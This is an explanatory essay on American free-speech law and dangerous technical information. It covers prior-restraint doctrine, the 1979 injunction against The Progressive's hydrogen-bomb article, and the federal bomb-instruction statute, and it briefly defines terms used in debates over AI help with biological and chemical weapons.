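# Dangerous Information, Free Speech and AI Help with Biological and Chemical Weapons

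## How American free-speech law treats dangerous information

Some true information can help a person kill many others: how a hydrogen bomb works, how to build an explosive, what might make a bird-flu virus spread more easily. In the United States, whether the government may keep such information from the public is a question about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts, officials, scientists and publishers have argued over it for decades. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because chatbots can answer questions about biology and chemistry, and some people who ask could be trying to make a weapon.

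Judges decide disputes over dangerous information using strict rules that earlier judges wrote mostly to protect newspapers that embarrassed officials and speakers who advocated revolt. Few of those judges had technical instructions in mind.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment provides that "Congress shall make no law . . . abridging the freedom of ...". Read literally, that forbids every restriction. Justice Hugo Black, who sat on the Supreme Court until 1971, read it that way, but most of his colleagues never agreed. As the Congressional Research Service noted in *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), there is little dispute that Congress may restrict some speech. It has always been harder to say when Congress may do so.

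Although the First Amendment names only Congress, it binds the whole federal government. State governments must respect the same freedoms under the Fourteenth Amendment, a point the U.S. Supreme Court treated as settled in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The First Amendment does not bind private companies. A journal editor who cuts a paragraph from a virology paper does not violate it, and neither does an AI company that trains its chatbot to refuse a question about nerve gas. A constitutional problem arises when a legislature, agency or court requires the refusal, or when officials coerce the company into it.

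### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, a view they inherited from English law. England once required printers to obtain a license. After that system ended, the jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as the absence of "previous restraints", and added that a person who published something illegal must take the consequences. American courts have gone well beyond Blackstone by also limiting punishment after publication, because a right to publish would mean little if the state could jail people for harmless publications the next day.

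In the autumn of 1927, a Minneapolis paper called The Saturday Press ran nine issues that accused the police chief of taking graft and consorting with gangsters, and other officials of doing nothing about it. A judge shut the paper down under a Minnesota law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The publisher could resume that kind of reporting only if he convinced a court that his charges were true and his motives good. In *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court called this "of the essence of censorship" and struck the law down as applied to such charges against officials. Anyone the paper had libeled could still sue.

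Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes conceded that the protection had limits. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question the government's power to stop publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The case was about police corruption, and he did not need the remark to decide it, but it is the closest thing in the older cases to a rule about dangerous information as such. A sailing date does harm only because an enemy can act on it, not because it persuades anyone.

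Forty years later the government tried to use this opening. It asked courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam, and in the Pentagon Papers case the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused. In a joint opinion of a few paragraphs, the Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not overcome it. The Court did not say what would have been enough, so lawyers turn to the separate opinions, in which the justices disagree.

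Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wrote the words that later courts and commentators rely on most. He believed the government was right about the danger of some of the documents, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, so the newspapers could publish. Justice William Brennan demanded proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. He also mentioned, without endorsing it, the idea that modern weapons might justify suppressing information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust", even in peacetime. The government had made no such allegation. Black and Justice William Douglas would have allowed no injunction against the press.

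These standards are hard to apply to information like a method of making a biological weapon. The possible harm is far greater than the sinking of a ship, but it is also less certain and less immediate, because somebody has to read the method, want to use it, get the materials and succeed. Stewart's test depends mainly on how certain, direct and immediate the damage is. Only Brennan's aside suggests that the scale of the harm alone might change the answer.

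White's opinion left the government two other routes. He objected to an injunction "at least in the absence of" a suitably limited authorization from Congress, and there was none in 1971. When the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, it had a statute to rely on. White also thought that a newspaper that defeated an injunction might still be prosecuted for publishing, and he said he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak for an injunction.

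Letting people publish and then punishing them can be defended even when the publication cannot be undone. A criminal court judges a definite publication under a law that Congress has already written, whereas a judge ruling on an injunction must predict harm, often in a hurry and from secret evidence. White pointed out that the disputed documents would stay sealed, so a ruling for the government would have given other courts little guidance. The defense is weaker for weapons information than for political secrets, because prosecuting someone after a mass killing cannot prevent those deaths.

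### Content-based restrictions and strict scrutiny

When a law punishes a publication rather than preventing it, a court first asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on publishing ways to make nerve gas is content-based. Content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeaker noise at night, face an easier test.

Most content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent full statement of the doctrine is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which concerned a Colorado ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The plaintiff was a counselor who only talked with her clients. The Court held, eight to one, that the ban regulated speech as applied to her and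 required much stricter review than the lower courts had given it. Colorado had called the therapy "conduct" and "treatment", but the Court said that relabeling speech does not change what it is. It also repeated an earlier warning that content-based rules rarely survive strict scrutiny.

Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute over a law restricting weapons information would be about whether the law is narrow enough. A law against publishing any method for altering a dangerous virus would apply to vaccine researchers as well as people planning attacks. A court would ask why Congress had not tried something narrower, such as controlling the materials or punishing only people who intend to help an attack.

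Colorado's law also discriminated by viewpoint, which courts treat as the worst kind of content-based rule. It allowed counselors to affirm a client's identity but forbade them to help change it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". She said the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny where there was no realistic prospect that officials were suppressing ideas they disliked. A ban on weapon recipes takes no side in any debate, so her reasoning should help defenders of such a ban, although she wrote for only two justices and was discussing speech in doctors' and counselors' offices.

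### The categories outside full protection

Laws against a few kinds of speech don't face strict scrutiny, because governments have long restricted such speech. The Court in *Chiles* named fraud, defamation and "fighting words", which are face-to-face insults likely to start a brawl. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) adds incitement, true threats and obscenity. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that speech that is unprotected when it comes from a human is also unprotected when it comes from a machine.

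"Dangerous information" is not on the list of unprotected categories, and a government that wanted to add it would need persuasive evidence of a long tradition of such restrictions. In *Chiles* the Court rejected Colorado's attempt to assemble a new category out of several older, narrower ones. In practice, a government that wants to avoid strict scrutiny has to fit weapons information into an existing category, and two are plausible.

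The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A television crew had filmed a hooded Ku Klux Klan leader at a rally on an Ohio farm, warning that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that effect. Vague talk of revenge at some future date does not meet that test.

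The other category is speech integral to criminal conduct. A robber who says "hand over the money" cannot plead free speech, and neither can a dealer who offers to sell drugs or a plotter who assigns his accomplices their tasks. The Court in *Chiles* said there must be a close causal connection between the words and a separate unlawful act. Earlier, in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging unlawful immigration by reading it narrowly, to cover only "purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The ACLU's summary, *United States v. Helaman Hansen*, explains that merely encouraging someone to break the law is not enough; the speaker must intend to bring about or assist particular unlawful acts.

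### Why accurate instructions fit none of these rules

Suppose a chemist writes an accurate manual on making a poison gas and posts it online, without urging anyone to use it. Two years later, a stranger follows the manual and kills forty people.

When the chemist published the manual, no prosecutor could have shown that deaths would surely and immediately follow, so Stewart's standard would have ruled out an injunction. The manual is not incitement, because he advocated nothing and two years is too long to count as imminent. He had no accomplice and no particular crime in mind, so his words were probably not integral to a crime. He did not defraud or defame anyone, because everything he wrote was true. That leaves the general rule, under which a law that punishes him for the manual is content-based and the government has to defend it under strict scrutiny.

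Lawyers use the term "crime-facilitating speech" for speech that gives someone information useful for committing a crime, whether or not the speaker wants the crime to happen. One response is that *Brandenburg*'s incitement test is the wrong test for such speech. The Congressional Research Service observed that the *Brandenburg* line of cases concerns political philosophies with a violent side, and that some might think its principles less suited to instruction in violent methods with no political content. That seems to describe the cases accurately, but it does not help the government much. If incitement is the wrong test, courts may well apply strict scrutiny instead, which the Service thought could be even harder for the government to meet.

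Small changes in the facts can change the result. Federal appeals courts have rejected First Amendment arguments from people accused of coaching clients through tax fraud or giving a particular person instructions for making illegal drugs. Unlike the chemist, those speakers knew whom they were helping and with what crime.

### When the listener is a terrorist group

The Supreme Court has upheld one important ban on teaching and advice, and the ruling depended on who was receiving the help. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to organizations that the government has listed as foreign terrorist groups. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* notes that the ban covers services, training and "expert advice or assistance". Under the definitions discussed in *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder*, "training" means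 teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice means advice based on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge.

The people who challenged the law had peaceful aims, including teaching the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, how to settle disputes through international law. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three in June 2010, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the government may ban even non-violent support such as legal advice. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the government needed specific evidence that lessons in peaceful negotiation would harm national security and had offered only "general assertion", a phrase EBSCO quotes.

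The decision helps anyone defending limits on weapons information. The Court in *Chiles* counts it as a strict-scrutiny case, which makes it a rare example of a content-based restriction that passed that test. And if teaching international law can be a crime, teaching chemistry surely can be too. But the ban covers only help for listed organizations, and people remain free to speak independently to the public, even in a group's favor. A manual that anyone can read, or a chatbot's answer to an unknown user, lacks the link to a listed organization on which the decision rested.

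### The AI terms and the civil-liberties groups

Weapons assistance is AI output that helps a user make or use a biological or chemical weapon. Uplift is how much more able a person is to make a weapon with an AI system than without it. If a chatbot only repeats what the user would soon have found in a library, the uplift is close to zero. A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to make its model decline or block dangerous requests. Safeguards are easiest to maintain while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Some developers instead release open weights, which means they publish the model's numerical parameters so that anyone can run and change it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

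The organizations whose views matter most here are American nonprofits that sue, lobby and file briefs on free speech:

- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, works on constitutional rights of every kind. Its lawyers represented the Klan leader in *Brandenburg*.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco group that dates from 1990, defends speech and privacy online and has long argued in court that computer code is speech.
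- The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) works on technology policy, mainly in Washington.
- The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began in 1999 as a defender of speech at universities and widened its work to the whole country in 2022.
- Smaller bodies include the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the National Coalition Against Censorship and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose brief the dissenting justices cited in *Hansen*.

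## The 1979 injunction against The Progressive's hydrogen-bomb article

In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee barred The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. His order stood for six months, and no higher court decided whether it was right. The case is still the leading American example of a court stopping a private publisher from printing information about a weapon.

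### From a draft to an injunction

The Progressive was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Sam Day, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland was a former Air Force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing scientists and officials, and visiting weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, according to *Born Secret* (1981) by DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues. The four, all physicists, reviewed Morland's draft and later gave evidence against the injunction. Their account is partisan but frank about the weak points on their own side.

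In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) described the "H-bomb secret" as a political tool that let officials dismiss critics of nuclear policy as uninformed while keeping those critics from learning more. He thought officials would lose that excuse if an amateur could work the secret out from open sources. The demonstration depended on his getting the physics right, so he could not leave it out.

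One of the magazine's reviewers passed a draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it and then gave it to the Department of Energy. On February 27, 1979, the editors sent the department their own copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained nuclear-weapons secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts, about a fifth of the text. The editors refused and said they would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. According to Lueders in *The H-Bomb Case Revisited*, President Jimmy Carter approved the lawsuit, writing "Good move, proceed" on a memo from his attorney general.

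Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. Lueders calls this the first time the government had censored a publication on national security grounds, although a court had briefly restrained the New York Times in 1971. Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, complained that Warren had not read the manuscript. Warren said from the bench that he would think "a long hard time before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

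Both sides then gathered sworn statements. The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy warned that publication would help other countries get hydrogen bombs, although the Secretary of State admitted that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge for himself. The witness who most impressed Warren was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led theoretical work on the first atomic bombs. Bethe swore that the article would "substantially hasten" the work of countries without a hydrogen bomb. More than half a dozen physicists supported the magazine. Two of them worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, including Ray Kidder, who had once had extensive responsibility for designing such weapons.

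Warren tried to avoid a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had suggested that the parties settle out of court, and Warren offered them a panel of five mediators. The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that the magazine's lawyer answered that its First Amendment rights were not negotiable. On March 26 Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until a court decides the whole case.

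The judge issued the injunction without hearing any witness cross-examined. Much of the technical evidence was secret, and the magazine's lawyers needed security clearances to read it. Morland, Knoll and Day refused clearances because accepting them would have bound them to permanent silence, so they could not see the secret evidence against them. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that the order barred him from even saying whether another newspaper's article on the subject was accurate.

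### The statute and the "born secret" doctrine

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital difference" between this case and the Pentagon Papers case. The Act supplied the authorization from Congress that Justice White had found missing in 1971.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The Act prohibits anyone from disclosing restricted data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, and it allows the government to ask a court to stop someone who is about to do so.

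Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person thought of it at home. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". Three days before the injunction, James Goodale (1979), who had been the New York Times's lawyer in the Pentagon Papers dispute, wrote in *‘Born Classified’* that the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had ever classified the information in Morland's article, leaked it or taken it from the government.

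Read literally, the definition has hardly any limits. News organizations asked in a brief whether a reporter could still describe the blast at Hiroshima. Morland noticed that it would cover even a wrong explanation of a hydrogen bomb, since that is still data about the bomb and nobody has declassified it. The "reason to believe" requirement ought to narrow the law, but the government argued that its own warnings to the editors had satisfied it, and that neither the editors nor the court could question those warnings. On that reading, an official could make any publisher a knowing offender just by phoning to warn them.

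Warren found the Act neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article. Even if he was right, the statute alone could not justify the injunction, since Congress cannot authorize what the First Amendment forbids. The ACLU argued that the Act was constitutional only if courts read the Pentagon Papers standard into it. But Warren held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute, so his ruling depended on his findings about harm.

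### Whether the harm was sure, direct and immediate

Under Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, the government had to show that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren held that it had. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, the exception that the Supreme Court had mentioned in *Near*. He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were old history and their release threatened little beyond embarrassment.

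That description of the 1971 Pentagon Papers case makes the government's position in 1979 look stronger than it was. Justices Stewart and White had ruled for the newspapers even though they expected some of the documents to do real damage.

Warren described the danger in tentative terms. The article "could possibly" let a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster and "could materially reduce" the time that certain countries needed to build one. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and a country would need a large industrial base and a corps of skilled scientists. In his legal conclusion, he wrote of the "likelihood" of direct and immediate injury. On appeal, a group of newspapers led by the New York Times pointed out that he had misquoted Stewart, whose word was "surely".

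Warren had a better argument about time. He observed that Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War, so a delay of a few years in getting a weapon can matter enormously. On this argument, the government only had to show that Morland was saving someone years of work on a bomb. This is a good reason to worry about the article, but it is hard to call the resulting harm immediate. A foreign government would have to read the piece, decide to build the weapon, spend billions of dollars, test it and then use or threaten to use it. Warren also noted that a nuclear war could now begin without warning, but this concerns how quickly countries that already have the bomb can use it, and the article could only affect how quickly a country got one.

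### When public facts become a secret

Morland said he had found everything in open sources or worked it out from them. The government argued that even public information could become secret once someone selected, combined and explained it, because the danger lay in presenting certain ideas together for the first time.

Warren took this seriously, and with some reason. He observed that Morland had to recognize which facts were relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses to write the article. He cited G. I. Taylor, the British physicist who estimated the power of the first nuclear explosion from photographs published in Life magazine. Few of the magazine's readers could have done the calculation. Warren also described a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked an elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction, an oversight no other nuclear physicist noticed for about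 a year. Ideas that look obvious afterwards can be hard to find, and a correct account saves its readers from following wrong ones. The argument matters again because AI systems can now assemble scattered facts for anyone who asks.

The defense answered this claim by quoting the appeals judge Learned Hand, who had faced a similar one in an espionage case. Hand wrote that once information is public, the forbidden advantage to a foreign country "cannot reside in facilitating its use by condensing and rearranging it". The magazine's scientists also disputed the claim on the facts. Theodore Postol, one of the four physicists behind *Born Secret*, swore that a competent physicist who looked at a diagram in a standard encyclopedia would reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours".

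DeVolpi and colleagues quote letters in which Kidder and Bethe disagreed about the published articles Kidder had listed. Kidder wrote that a national study group working on the problem could not possibly miss these articles, or fail to understand them once they lay side by side. Bethe replied that their real disagreement was over whether one considered the articles "independently, or collected together". Kidder's point seems stronger in this case, because a government able to build a hydrogen bomb has physicists and librarians and would certainly put the articles together. An assembled account saves the most work for people with little training, but they had no chance of building this weapon. Bethe's distinction would matter more for a weapon that needed less industry.

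The government's position weakened further in May 1979, when Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, showed that a secret weapons-laboratory report was on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified it by mistake. A second report had also been available there, and the government conceded that it contained all three of the ideas the injunction was meant to suppress. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. On June 15 he refused, in an opinion that the defendants could not read. He held that an accidental declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and that among the publications the defense had cited, only Morland's article gave a full and accurate account of all three ideas.

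The finding that the article was accurate was also wrong. Kidder said in a secret statement that no American weapon he knew of worked the way Morland described, and Morland later conceded that he had got one of the three ideas partly wrong. The government then had to argue that a foreign scientist who was stuck would read an incorrect explanation, correct it and carry on. That is possible, but a scientist who could correct it probably needed less help than the government claimed.

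By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland's article was essentially right, whereas a reader in February 1979 would have had no way of knowing whether an amateur's guess was correct. The government's lawyers admitted this in a closed filing, and its public affidavits gave further detail. DeVolpi and colleagues complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that these statements gave away more than the article had. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it. DeVolpi and his colleagues concluded that if the officials' claims about the danger were true, the lawsuit had made the country less safe.

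Making a fact's secrecy depend on what a writer puts next to it also creates a legal problem. As the four physicists objected, the government would then never really declassify anything. A journalist could check every source and still have no way to tell whether the finished article was legal.

### Whether the public needed the technical detail

Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He thought the magazine would lose little by dropping the physics, because it could still make its argument about secrecy.

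Many people on the magazine's side partly agreed with the judge. Before the lawsuit, DeVolpi and colleagues had told the editors that many of the details did not seem relevant to Morland's case and that he could make it with fewer. One of them, Gerald Marsh, later swore that he generally accepted the judge's statement but denied that the article contained the kind of details the judge meant, since it had general ideas and no measurements.

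The defense had two answers. The first was that policy debates do depend on technical facts. Alexander DeVolpi had just written a book disputing the government's position that no treatment could make plutonium from power stations useless for weapons. American energy policy was based on that position, and the supporting data was secret. To challenge it, DeVolpi had to work out some of the physics of weapons himself, and under a literal reading of the Act his whole book was restricted data. Another writer, Amory Lovins, had to do the same kind of work to reach the opposite conclusion from DeVolpi's in the journal Nature. Even if DeVolpi was wrong about plutonium, a strictly applied doctrine would have stopped both men from publishing, and the public would have had to rely on the government's account.

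This example is more persuasive than Morland's article. DeVolpi needed technical information to contest a particular policy, whereas Morland mainly wanted to prove that outsiders could get it. Morland's lawyers nonetheless called the article political speech. Showing that outsiders could learn an official secret is relevant to whether the secrecy is justified, and the article could not have shown this without the physics.

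Knoll, Day and Morland argued on appeal that the First Amendment does not let a court decide what a publication needs to print to make its point. The legal scholar Mary Cheh, whom DeVolpi and colleagues quote, explained in 1980 why Warren's approach would nearly always favor the censor. If a court weighs one piece of information against a possible disaster and asks whether the public needs it, "the answer will invariably be 'no.'" Few single facts are indispensable to public debate, but if courts withheld every fact that wasn't, the public would know very little.

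### The unequal cost of error

Warren finally decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that the first mistake could be corrected, since voters can repeal a bad law and a higher court can reverse a bad judgment, but that nobody can bring back the dead. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also argued that people must be alive to enjoy free speech.

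Warren's comparison leaves out probability. In any dispute about a weapon of mass destruction, someone can cite annihilation as a possible result of publishing, so a judge who compares only the size of the losses will always suppress the article. The expected harm from publishing is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by how much publication raises its probability. Warren never estimated that increase. His own findings suggest it was small: five countries already had hydrogen bombs, any other country would need a huge industrial effort to build one, and part of the material was already in print.

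The benefit of an injunction also depends on whether it keeps the information secret. Morland had been handing out copies of his manuscript since January, and one later turned up in Australia. If the information was going to get out anyway, the order could at most delay its release, and it drew attention to what the government wanted to hide.

I don't think these objections dispose of the argument, however.

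The Pentagon Papers standard has the opposite fault of largely ignoring the size of the harm. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a city is far worse than the same chance of embarrassing an ambassador, and a sensible rule would treat them differently. Warren's reasoning would also be stronger for a weapon that a few people could make without a state's help. The Federation of American Scientists had raised that possibility in its brief, and Warren repeated it in his opinion. The Federation said that research on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

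### How the case ended

The magazine appealed. By August the government was also arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all, because it is not an "essential part of any exposition of ideas". This startled even the government's critics. The Chicago Tribune objected that in a technological age many of the most important public disputes are technical. Three appeals judges heard the case in Chicago on September 13.

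The appeals court never ruled, because of a letter by Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California. Hansen had followed the case and, as a hobby, had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He wrote his own account of how the bomb works in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and on September 15 the government got an order forbidding the Daily Californian, the Berkeley student paper, to print it. The next day the Madison Press Connection, a small paper run by striking journalists, published it in full. On September 17 the Justice Department announced that it was dropping its cases against The Progressive and the Daily Californian.

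Hansen had not seen Morland's article, so his letter is evidence that a second amateur could reach roughly the same conclusions. The evidence is imperfect because one of the magazine's expert witnesses had sent Hansen a copy of the physicists' letter to Senator Glenn, which drew attention to what the government's affidavits had confirmed.

The appeals court lifted the injunction on September 28, and The Progressive printed the article unaltered in its November issue. The Justice Department investigated whether the people involved had committed crimes and announced a year later that it would not prosecute anyone.

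### Who defended the magazine

The ACLU first filed a friend-of-the-court brief with Judge Warren, arguing as an organization that was not a party to the case. On appeal, its lawyers represented Knoll and Day, while the magazine and Morland had their own lawyers.

In its first brief, the ACLU, the country's main civil-liberties group, contested the government's proof but did not argue that weapons information could never be dangerous enough to suppress. It argued that the Constitution bars prior restraints on the press except perhaps in extraordinarily narrow circumstances, and it called the government's affidavits "conclusory or speculative, or both". No official had sworn that publication would surely cause harm. But the ACLU acknowledged that the Pentagon Papers opinions left open a restraint on "a narrowly defined category of technical information" if publishing it would surely cause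 direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It asked Warren to appoint independent experts to help him decide whether the article would cause such damage. He declined, saying that more experts would only mean more opinions. The ACLU also said the case was not about whether the government could prosecute someone after publication.

Others who cared about free speech also wanted the magazine to give in. Knoll recalled telegrams and calls from leading figures in the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists, urging him not to publish and not to fight. Some feared the article itself, and others feared that the Supreme Court would use such an unsympathetic case to set a bad precedent. The Federation's director, Jeremy Stone, said the magazine owed it to the rest of the press not to provoke a fight it might lose. Knoll thought this was self-defeating, because a First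 Amendment that could survive only if nobody used it was already lost.

Newspapers came to side with The Progressive as the case went on. In March James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors to seek their support. The Washington Post, which had fought the government in the Pentagon Papers case, urged the magazine to cut the disputed passages voluntarily. On March 11 the New York Times called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but two weeks later it accused the government of trying to intimidate the judge. In May the board of the American Society of Newspaper Editors hesitated for a day, then voted unanimously to join the appeal without taking a position on the article itself. By September the New York Times, the Boston Globe, the Chicago Tribune and dozens of magazines had joined briefs supporting The Progressive.

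Scientific American was among those that filed briefs in the case, and it drew on its own experience of censorship. In 1950, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *H-Bomb “Secret” Explodes*, officials seized and burned 3,000 copies of the magazine in a similar dispute.

Some journalists stayed unhappy after the government dropped its case. In *H-bomb secrets and prior restraint*, published that December, Littlewood regretted that the issue had come up through an article that readers might see as contributing to nuclear proliferation. He also thought the magazine had been wrong to submit the article to the government before deciding that it did not need permission. He warned that courts were ready to move against the press whenever public support weakened, and he doubted that the public cared much about prior restraint.

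### What the case is worth as precedent

Other judges may find the reasoning in Warren's opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one was a preliminary ruling that an appeals court later set aside. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* says the opinion still provides precedent for rulings on classified information, which is true only in this weak sense.

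The magazine's lawyers had tried to get a proper ruling, telling the appeals court that the same dispute could easily arise again and the government could always avoid review by dropping a case after censoring someone for a few months. Knoll had suspected for some time that officials would take the first chance to drop the case without embarrassment, and DeVolpi and colleagues agreed that the Hansen letter gave them one. The government lost its injunction but kept the "born secret" doctrine intact. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the six months of censorship would remain "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations and other courts".

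Morland was disappointed for a different reason. He had wanted a major public argument about whether the government may keep such secrets at all. His lawyers concentrated on showing that this secret was already out, because that was the safest way to win. The defendants therefore claimed only a right to print what others had already printed, a defense that would give little help to a writer who found something new and dangerous.

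He also argued that time had proved the officials wrong, because more than twenty years after publication the acknowledged hydrogen-bomb powers were the same five countries as in 1979. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had first told him that millions would suffer, wrote in 1984 that ending the mystery had probably helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by taking the scientific glory out of designing them. Morland's count is less certain now, because India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, which many experts doubt, and North Korea announced one in 2017. No public evidence connects either program to the article. Still, the slow spread is weak evidence that publication was harmless, since treaties, cost and the difficulty of getting nuclear material would have slowed it anyway.

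DeVolpi and colleagues, who defended the magazine, supported classifying the government's own sensitive data. They reported that the scientists and lawyers on their side broadly agreed on keeping the more revealing of the two laboratory reports protected, since it contained measurements and test results that no outsider could have deduced. They objected to the government's claim over ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves.

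The Department of Energy could have pressed that claim again in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford published a memoir of his work on the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) noted that the department's reviewers objected to parts of the text but did not try to force Ford to change it or to block the book. Newspapers covered the dispute, and the book reached number one in Amazon's physics category.

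## Bomb-making instructions and the federal law on intent

In 1979 the government tried to block an article before publication. Congress took a different approach to ordinary bombs with a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which since 1999 has made it a crime to teach bomb-making for the purpose of violence, or to teach it to someone the teacher knows is planning violence. The statute also applies to chemical and biological weapons. Manuals on explosives remain legal to print, sell and own.

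### The hearing after Oklahoma City

A truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City on April 19, 1995. Within hours, somebody had posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. Three weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such material. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution* that civil-liberties witnesses said the First Amendment protected most of it and that nobody could really control it.

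Berman (1995), executive director of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued in *Testimony of Jerry Berman* that publishing a bomb manual is protected speech. His first recommendation was "Don't criminalize pure speech". He relied on the incitement test from *Brandenburg* and on what he called the "speech plus" doctrine, under which the government needs some action, or evidence of action, beyond the words. He thought even violent words online were a long way from causing harm because internet readers are scattered around the world, unlike angry demonstrators circling a courthouse, who might storm it.

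Berman's reasoning works better for speeches than for instructions. Distance makes an audience less likely to lose its temper and riot, but someone with a manual can follow it alone and calmly a month later.

In a footnote, Berman set aside the hydrogen-bomb case because the feared harm there was much greater and because anyone could find ordinary bomb-making information in libraries, chemistry textbooks and farming manuals. This part of his argument would not apply to instructions that were hard to find and could help someone kill thousands.

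The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group, sent Frank Tuerkheimer as a witness. He had been the federal prosecutor in Wisconsin when the government sued The Progressive, and he said he had probably been the least enthusiastic member of its legal team. In *Statement of Professor Frank Tuerkheimer on the Internet and the First Amendment* (1995), he opposed court orders against bomb-making information and doubted that a terrorist would obey one. With one day to prepare, he had found a list of books on explosives in his university's engineering and agriculture libraries, and he attached eight pages from the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

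Tuerkheimer said, however, that if Congress found a real need, it could consider a criminal law against spreading information electronically while knowing that this furthers certain crimes. He compared such a law to mail fraud laws, which punish the fraud without restricting the mail.

The Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995) reports the ACLU's position on the bill. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California first proposed punishing anyone who shared information with reason to know that people could use it to make a bomb. Don Haines, an ACLU lawyer, said newspapers would have broken the law under that version by describing the Oklahoma City bomb. He preferred the version the Senate passed, which required the speaker to intend or know of a criminal use. But he said it still attacked speech rather than action, and was unnecessary because conspiracy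 law already covered people who help with crimes.

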